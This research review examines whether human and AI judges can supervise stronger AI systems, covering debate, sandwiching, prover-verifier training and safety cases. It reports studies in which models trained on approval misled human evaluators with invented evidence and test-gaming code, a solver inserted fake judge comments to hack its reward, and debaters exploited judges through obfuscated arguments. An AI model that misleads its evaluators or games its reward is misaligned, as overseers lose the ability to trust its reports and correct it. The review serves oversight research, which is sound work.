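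In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, telling doctors which patient data had influenced the AI's recommendation did not significantly change how closely they followed it. Some doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Lay participants might not have noticed this, so a weak explanation may persuade them but put experts off.

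Doctors have gained most from AI that points to something they can inspect. According to Sánchez, a detection program used during colonoscopy in one trial with 685 patients raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A marked spot on a screen, like the highlighted route in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest maze, is much quicker to check than an argument for a diagnosis.

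### Law students and default judgments

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments against people who have not responded to debt lawsuits. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, using files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and links its explanation to highlighted passages in the files.

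The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. They compared 204 case reviews done with the assistant to 204 done without it, each limited to ten minutes.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
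| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The averages for the assistant and each group come from the published scores on the seven requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They also scored about a point higher than the assistant alone, but the researchers did not find this difference statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on every requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

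This result is encouraging for the use of cited evidence, accompanied by a verdict, in professional work. But the assistant outscored the unaided students by only four points, and its advantage was mostly in searching long files. The answer key was also written by law students, research assistants who spent an average of 14 minutes each per case and settled answers by majority vote of three. The study therefore tests whether AI helps people find things they could have found with more time, not whether they can judge work that is beyond them.

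The students also erred in the opposite direction from the court, by being too suspicious. When they said that a case failed the last-payment requirement, they were right only 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it. Much of their improvement came from approving valid cases. The court approved all 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment entirely. Staff who almost never reject a case can't gain much from fewer wrongful rejections. They would need help spotting serious defects, and there is little evidence that the assistant provides it. 11 of the reviews involved such a defect, and students caught eight without the assistant and nine with it.

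### What changes for an expert supervisor

Experts differ from lay participants in more than knowledge, and some of the differences count against them.

| Difference | Likely effect on expert supervisors |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Better, because fewer wrong answers look plausible |
| Ability to spot a decisive detail | Better, if the AI's error leaves one to find |
| Training | Better at first, but worse if skills fade through reliance on AI |
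| Time | Worse, if they have many cases to review |
| Tools | Better, unless the tools are AI systems with the same faults |
| Pay and stakes | Better if they feel accountable, worse if a deadline rewards approval |
| Teamwork | Better if colleagues make different mistakes |
| Beliefs about the system | Either, depending on whether they trust it too much or too little |

Experts don't always act on a problem they notice. In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice 1.0 points lower than that of correct advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower, so radiologists were better at noticing the problem. Many still gave the wrong diagnosis. The most misleading cases included X-rays where the crucial sign was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that doctors are known to overlook.

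Training people to use AI has not solved this. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had been taught about AI's limitations.

This skill can also decline. In another study in the review, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things may also have changed in that time. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), summarised in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without AI, and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average they were not significantly faster. Future supervisors who train with AI may therefore know less than today's experts.

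Bonuses did little for the judges in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, but professionals have a different kind of stake in their decisions. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people rely less blindly on a system when they feel accountable for their own decisions. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues that found the same. We don't know from either source what happens when a supervisor is accountable for finishing on time as well as for being right.

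Experts' stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet followed it just as often. In the 2023 experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists did not rate advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, and were more confident in their diagnoses when they saw that label.

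Professionals also rarely work alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where one radiologist reviews the AI's findings, a senior colleague audits the decisions and a safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance. Each layer is another chance to catch an error, but people with the same training may miss the same things, and each may assume that someone else has checked.

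### Are lay results a lower bound?

Even if lay results can't predict how well experts will do, they might set a lower bound on it. On this view, a method that works for people who know little should work at least as well for people who know more. Good lay results would then be reassuring, but bad ones wouldn't indicate how experts would do, since experts might succeed where lay people fail.

One version of the claim is that experts with the method will be right at least as often as lay people with it. The other is that the method will improve experts' accuracy by at least as much as it improves lay people's. Jain and colleagues' results contradict the second version, because quotations helped the earlier raters but not the practised ones, who had less to learn from them. The results are consistent with the first version, since practised raters with quotations were about as accurate as the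 earlier raters with them, or slightly better.

The accuracy version could still fail if experts reject good advice that lay people would accept. A layperson who copied out GPT-4's answers in the diagnosis trial would have scored 92%, well above the physicians who used it. Experts might also have worse working conditions. The Los Angeles court had experienced staff but granted all 92 requests in the sample, whereas law students with more time and an explicit checklist caught most of the serious defects in their cases. Experts may also start with strong opinions, which will make them less likely than someone with no opinion to challenge an AI that agrees with them.

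Lay judges' accuracy is a lower bound on experts' accuracy only if the questions and the AI stay the same. Organisations will ask experts to supervise more capable systems than the ones in these experiments, on work that lay people could not attempt. Virologists reviewing an AI's plan for a vaccine, for example, could score lower than the 78% that lay judges scored on short stories.

### Specialists outside their own field

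The argument that results from lay participants transfer to experts is strongest when the experts have to judge work outside their expertise. Suppose an AI designs a drug and a clinical trial to test it. A chemist can check the synthesis, but may be no better than a layperson on the trial's statistics or the law on consent. If AI systems combine more fields than anyone can master, every supervisor will be a layperson for most of the work. Even skilled scientists did poorly on GPQA questions from other sciences.

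Family doctors who diagnose skin conditions are a mild example. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners saw images of skin lesions and then findings that supposedly came from an AI. When the findings were wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also became more confident in wrong answers after seeing them from GPT-4. The doctors made the same error despite their medical training, on a task only slightly outside their speciality.

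*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. For a question with K possible answers, each from a different field, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. The reply either identifies the correct answer or rules out one option.

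Answers that specialists have ruled out are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy. A right answer never matches the excluded option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the excluded option and A is its accuracy, then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate this.

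Estimating accuracy from exclusions requires a larger sample. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions, which is about four in this example. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, Yin and colleagues estimated the AI's accuracy at 10.75% from exclusions and 19.35% from ordinary labels, and the estimate from exclusions had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier results. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. With four options, a one-point error in q becomes a three-point error in A.

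Yin and colleagues tested the method with simulated specialists rather than real ones. They generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, so every simulated specialist was perfectly reliable. The method also needs questions whose possible answers divide neatly by field. It would not reveal, for example, that a drug safe for the heart and the kidneys is dangerous when taken with a common painkiller. It measures how often an AI is right across many questions, whereas a supervisor usually has to decide whether to accept one piece of work. The method also assumes that specialists are still reliable authorities in their own fields, which may not remain true.

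### What supervisors of AI research would have to do

Supervising AI research is harder than choosing between two answers. The supervisor has to decide which parts of a project to examine, notice what is missing and judge whether the results support the conclusion. *Comprehension Audits* sets out what a responsible person should understand before an AI laboratory builds on an AI's work.

Under this proposal, independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. At least one person must thoroughly understand each of these:

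- how the design works and why the team chose it
- how the software behaves, including its algorithms, security and tests
- how the work proceeded and why the team changed course

The team must know the findings and their analysis well and show that it took proper care with them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field does not know. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work.

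A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise poor understanding. No laboratory has yet tried the process. A team could also understand its work perfectly and still be wrong, so an audit can't replace a check on the results.

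*Comprehension Audits* also argues that the volume of AI's output will overwhelm supervisors long before its difficulty does. In an analysis of open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell to 36% of the overall early-2024 rate by mid-2026. The rate for code with no detected AI use also fell, to 46%, and the rate would fall whenever people wrote more code and reviewers made the same number of comments. Still, if the argument is right, the most relevant lay experiments are those that gave people too little time, such as the five-minute story questions, rather than those on unfamiliar subjects.

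The audit suggests a measure for experiments with human judges. After a judge has decided, the researcher could take the AI away and ask the judge to explain the answer or say what would change it. Two judges with the same score might do very differently on this test if one followed the AI's reasoning and the other just accepted its verdict.

### Varying expertise on the same questions

None of these studies compares lay people with experts on the same questions, with and without explanations, for both right and wrong answers from an AI. Gaube and colleagues' two X-ray experiments come closest, but one had no explanations and the other had no wrong advice.

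A better design would have surgeons and lawyers judge the same surgery and law questions, such as those in *FindTheFlaws*, so that each person is an expert on half of the questions and an outsider on the rest. A difference between expert and outsider judgments could then not come from surgeons being generally more careful than lawyers, or better at reading arguments. Adding lay participants would show whether specialists outside their field behave like laypeople. Each group would need to judge some questions without help, some with the AI's bare answer and some with its explanation.

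Researchers could also test the second premise directly by varying the AI. They might pair experts with a strong model and lay people with a weaker one, so that the experts face the larger gap, and see whether the explanation has the same effect on both groups. They could settle what Jain and colleagues could not by randomly assigning half of a group of new raters to practise for several weeks before the experiment, while the other half start straight away. A cheap pilot could use AI judges of different strengths, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that they would not respond to explanations as people do.

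The main obstacle is finding enough experts. Suppose judges are right about 70% of the time and an explanation helps lay people ten percentage points more than it helps experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 660 independent judgments in each of four groups: lay people and experts, with and without the explanation. Gaube and colleagues limited their 2021 experiment to eight X-rays so that enough doctors would finish it, and their 138 radiologists judged wrong advice only 276 times.

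## From today's systems to stronger ones trained to convince

In most experiments with human judges, the AI was not trained on the judges' verdicts. Future supervisors may face an AI that developers have trained to give explanations judges approve of. The AI may also be more capable, and the questions harder. These three changes can happen separately, and each could undermine different findings.

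### Three changes a present-day experiment can miss

If the AI stays the same and only the questions get harder, judges will know fewer of the answers themselves, so they can no longer beat the AI by trusting their own knowledge where they have it and deferring to the AI elsewhere. Quotations should still help when a passage or two can settle the question, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, but they will help less when the answer depends on a long calculation or hundreds of documents. Over-reliance on the AI should persist, because checking a harder answer takes more effort but accepting it doesn't.

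A more capable AI gives fewer wrong answers, but the ones it gives are harder to spot. Some of Recchia and colleagues' judges avoided wrong answers by drawing out contradictions, but that won't work against an AI that is consistently wrong. Judges should still accept right answers, but to catch wrong ones they will need something besides the AI's own account, such as a source or a second AI. The second AI can improve along with the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics, although their answers are also harder to criticise.

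Training an AI to win judges' approval can do harm without making it more capable. This training removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the others, so findings that depend on careless errors, such as self-contradiction, are the least likely to hold for an AI trained this way. Majority voting should still help, except where the AI has learned to exploit a weakness that most judges share. Judges' tendency to accept a wrong verdict when it comes with reasons should persist and probably get worse. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were already less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

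### Approval rose without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects human evaluators. They started with two small language models, one that answered QuALITY story questions and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then trained each model further with a reward meant to imitate human approval.

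For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

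Evaluators then judged answers written before and after this training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

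| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

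The answers barely became more accurate. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Before training, the story model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Training therefore removed some of the contradictions that Recchia and colleagues' judges relied on. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its mistake was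 easier to find.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of apparent approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm.

The evaluators worked quickly and without a critic or opposing debater, so the study doesn't show whether such help would have exposed misleading arguments from the trained models. The models were also small by today's standards. The researchers focused on a different selection of questions early in the study and later reweighted the results to correct for this.

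One further test raises a problem for experiments that instruct an AI to lie. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but a similar detector did little better than chance on the models in this study. An AI that has learned to mislead through ordinary training may differ from one told to mislead, so judges who can resist the instructed AI may not be able to resist one that learned through training.

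### Training solutions to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make training help the judge. They used school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, rated them. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
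2. The prover practises two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns the most for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. The contractors became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. However, that result comes from a pilot study whose design may have been flawed, according to Kirchner and colleagues.

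Training for correct answers alone produced the most accurate model. It also led the model to solve each problem several ways in a row, and later to write largely unintelligible solutions. Contractors took longer to check these solutions and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. The researchers call the accuracy a developer gives up to get checkable solutions a "legibility tax".

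Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers made their models less misleading, so the two studies' results seem to conflict. But the studies used different tasks and amounts of training, and a model has less room to ramble when it writes a short program or chooses between two answers. Together, the results suggest that rewarding correct answers removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't guarantee an explanation that people can follow.

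The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to check. The researchers couldn't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the problems at the extremes, but the result suggests that a judge can be too close to the AI in capability as well as too far below it.

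The method requires known answers during training, so developers can't apply it directly to the questions for which they most need oversight. They would have to train on other questions and hope that the clear style carries over.

### Training by debate, with AI judges

Early attempts to train debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate, until *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain in 2024. The judges in that study and in the 2026 work below are AIs, so the results apply to human supervisors only by analogy.

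*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the solver earned reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver criticised each solution before the judge decided, and earned reward when the judge rejected the solution.

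Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What rewarded the solver | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
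| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But debate training ran at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for solving problems. Slower learning could explain some of the delay before the solver began to exploit the judge.

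The success depended on word limits. Without them, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

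In a separate test, a critic earned reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of its assessments. An AI may therefore fail to convince its supervisor of the correct answer even when it can identify that answer and is rewarded for conveying it.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier maths problems. Solutions improved there too, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with a solution, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A developer who wants only a better solver might tolerate this, but a supervisor who has to accept or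 reject a particular piece of work could not.

People might resist some of these tricks and fall for others. Carro and colleagues found that human and AI judges responded differently to the same debates. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman AI. But if developers use each generation of AI to judge the next, experiments with AI judges will be direct evidence about that practice.

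### Estimating a trend

One experiment gives the result for one group of judges and one AI. To predict what will happen with a stronger AI, researchers need to see how the result changes:

1. Choose questions with a reliable answer key.
2. Recruit judges of several strengths, choose AIs of several strengths, and measure how each does alone.
3. For each pairing, measure how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.
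4. Fit a curve to the weaker pairings and check whether it predicts the strongest one.
5. Only then extend the curve beyond the data.

Forecasts of how well judges will supervise stronger AI depend heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. Suppose judges catch 80%, 70% and 60% of wrong answers when the AI is one, two and three steps ahead of them. At six steps, a straight line predicts that they will catch 30%. A logistic curve, which levels off near zero, predicts about 25%, and a curve that falls by the same proportion at each step predicts 39%. All three fit the data to within a percentage point. None of them would predict a sudden drop if the AI learned at step five to stop contradicting itself.

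Engels and colleagues fitted trends of this kind in 2025, using AIs on both sides of four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured capability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given Elo gap, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

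They also considered nested oversight, in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all five steps in a five-step chain succeed 59% of the time. Extrapolating from these games assumes that general capability predicts skill at oversight, and that the relationship stays the same beyond the systems tested.

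*Debate Helps Weak Judges* gives a reason to doubt that the gap in general capability is enough. It compared debate with open consultancy for five pairs of models. The gains in the table are on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debating model's score alone | Judge's score alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
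| Code (gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code (Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate helped one ten times as much as the other. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Researchers who use this pattern as a forecast have to assume that it holds beyond these five pairs.

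In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) adds maths problems and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. With a threshold, the benefit of debate would rise abruptly as judges became more capable, and researchers could miss that rise if they tested only judges on one side of the threshold.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the gap in ability between model and judge, or the judge's own ability, determines how far training can exploit the judge. Wang trained small models on school maths problems in 12 model-judge pairings, using the AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge accepted more answers after training in every pairing where Wang recorded its acceptance rate, but no model's accuracy rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, accuracy fell from 33%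 to 2%.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply. A judge's lead over the model it was judging had a weaker link with how deeply it was fooled, and that link could have been due to chance. In one planned comparison, the judge with the bigger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is about judges that are less capable than the models they supervise.

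With people, researchers can vary expertise, time and the AI model. They can also imitate training pressure without retraining anything. In best-of-n selection, the AI writes many answers and the researcher keeps the one that a judge or reward model rates highest out of n. If the pool has N answers and r is an answer's rank, with N the best, the chance of selecting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 answers, the top-rated one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The research group Arcadia Alignment used this method with AI judges. On coding problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval produced answers that did better with the judge but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect.

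A study could show human judges the most convincing of one, four, 16 or 64 candidate explanations and record how many wrong answers the judges accept at each level. A steep rise would suggest that results from models not trained to convince won't hold once models are. A flat line would be weaker evidence that the results will hold, because selection can only find explanations the model would already write, while training can teach it new ones.

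### When nobody can find the flaw

A critic is most useful when it can point to the mistake. But in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long case with a flaw that neither side can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It is in fact the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob has run a test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is beyond both debaters. Alice argues as follows:

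1. If the number had factors, at least one would be no larger than its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁰.
2. She divides the range up to 10³⁰⁰ in half and claims that neither half contains a factor.
3. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he guesses. Alice divides that half in the same way.
4. After about 1,000 divisions, one candidate remains. The judge divides the 600-digit number by it, and it isn't a factor.

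Bob has roughly a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of guessing right every time. The judge sees him challenge Alice's argument and fail, even though he was right. By contrast, when they argued about the number of primes below a million, Bob could count the primes in each half, so he knew which claim to attack.

Bob can get around this problem by taking the judge through his own test, which is simple arithmetic. The problem is more serious when the honest side has good grounds for its view but no such proof. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because many sound arguments are long, and an opponent will fail to find a flaw in those too.

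*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes two theoretical replies by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In one, doubly-efficient debate (2023), the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having far more. This doesn't help if the honest side has no manageable way to establish the truth.

The second reply, from 2025, is prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Bob could say he is unsure about both halves instead of having to name the false one. The estimates still have to be consistent with each other. If exactly one of 1,000 similar steps is false, each step is 99.9% likely to be true, but the argument certainly fails. Treating the steps as independent would give it a 37% chance of being sound.

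In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents in this game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

To measure the problem directly, researchers could plant one error in a long argument, without telling the opposing debater where it is, and mix such arguments with sound ones of the same length. If human judges accept both kinds equally often, the debate isn't helping them tell the two apart.

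### Yudkowsky and Hubinger on Cotra's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on a draft of Cotra's sandwiching proposal in 2021. He thought sandwiching could lead to the important question of how people can safely use an AI that is good at finding arguments that fool them. Researchers could test whether a method protects people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check the results. He warned against trying too many times or using too capable a system, since the checkers could then be fooled as well.

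Yudkowsky also wanted researchers to state explicitly any conditions that might hold in an experiment but not later. The AI might be too weak to model human psychology in detail. The method might have worked only because researchers optimised the AI's answers lightly. The experiment's environment might have been unchanging, while a powerful AI would change the world around it. Wen and colleagues' results support his concern about optimisation, because ordinary training of two small models was enough to make evaluators much worse at their task.

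Yudkowsky mainly hoped the proposal would draw attention to how little anyone understood about GPT-3. Nobody knew where its medical knowledge was or how to make the model use it. Hubinger thought research into language models' inner workings was the most valuable kind of standard machine learning research. Cotra replied that her proposal had room for both approaches. She had emphasised judges who are harder to fool because that problem was concrete and progress on it was easy to recognise. She added research on models' inner workings to her draft as an option, but said she wasn't the right person to argue for it.

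Hubinger also feared that projects to make models useful would turn into product engineering. He preferred to ask researchers to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra thought this would lead them to correct errors that people could already see, and she wanted them to work on tasks where the AI was better than people. Hubinger called this a good point and became more favourable to her proposal, though he still worried about wasted engineering.

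Rohin Shah, Cotra and Hubinger disagreed about how to use tools that reveal a model's reasoning. Shah suggested using them to train models to reach the right answer for the right reason. Cotra worried that a model might learn only to look good to the tools, much as Wen and colleagues' models later learned to look good to evaluators. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable as long as only the training process was working against the tools, but that it would already be too late if a model was actively trying to deceive them.

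### Answer keys beyond the experts

Sandwiching uses experts to grade the results, but a researcher could do without them if the right answers came from another source. Khan and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all used questions that people had already answered. For questions that nobody has answered yet, a researcher could use a proof checker or wait until the answer is known.

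Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a formal proof. An AI could settle an open mathematical question, and Lean could confirm the proof before anyone published it. Mathematicians would then read arguments in ordinary language for both the true answer and the false one, and decide which to believe. Even the leading experts in the field wouldn't already know the answer.

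Such a test would have its own weaknesses. Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, so someone must still confirm that the statement matches the question put to judges. A failed proof doesn't show that a statement is false, so the researchers would also need questions where the AI had proved the statement false. Judges may also do better on mathematics than on policy advice, because a mathematical argument has definite steps to check.

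Arcadia Alignment has tested debate on Lean problems, but with AI judges. Adding a critic made the selected proofs more accurate, while letting the prover reply to the critic made them less accurate. Replies helped on the coding and logic tasks. An experiment with human mathematicians would therefore need to test the critic and the reply separately.

For other subjects, later events can serve as the answer key. Judges might read an AI's argument that a drug trial will succeed or that an experiment will give a certain result, state a probability, and wait. Nobody, including the experimenter, could leak the answer. But the results might take months or years. A well-reasoned forecast can also turn out wrong, so researchers would need many questions to tell good judgment from luck. They would also have to choose events whose outcomes they could safely wait for.

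### What a safety case would need from these experiments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which debate training helps make an AI honest. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the argument requires debate to supply a trustworthy reward and also depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

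Experiments with judges are most directly relevant to the training reward. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones. But a safety case requires a limit on how many wrong answers judges still accept, and a reduction doesn't provide one.

Even if judges reject all of 300 independent wrong answers, the researcher can be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than about 1% of similar ones, but not that they would accept none. This limit applies only to similar answers, and an AI's answers before training are a poor guide to its answers afterwards. The 300 should therefore come from an AI that has trained against these judges or others like them.

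Convergence means the debaters have trained long enough to settle on their best strategies. Kenton and colleagues tested for convergence by matching debaters from different stages of training. Neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the training, though more training or a different method might have found better strategies.

Exploration means the AI tries enough strategies that training can reward the honest ones. Human judges can't test this, because they see only the arguments the AI makes. In experiments with planted flaws, they can help test the assumption about obfuscated arguments.

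A developer would also need new evidence after deployment if the AI continued to train on its supervisors' verdicts. The developer could mix questions with known answers into the supervisors' ordinary work and check whether they accept more wrong answers over time. This would work only if neither the supervisors nor the AI could recognise the test questions.
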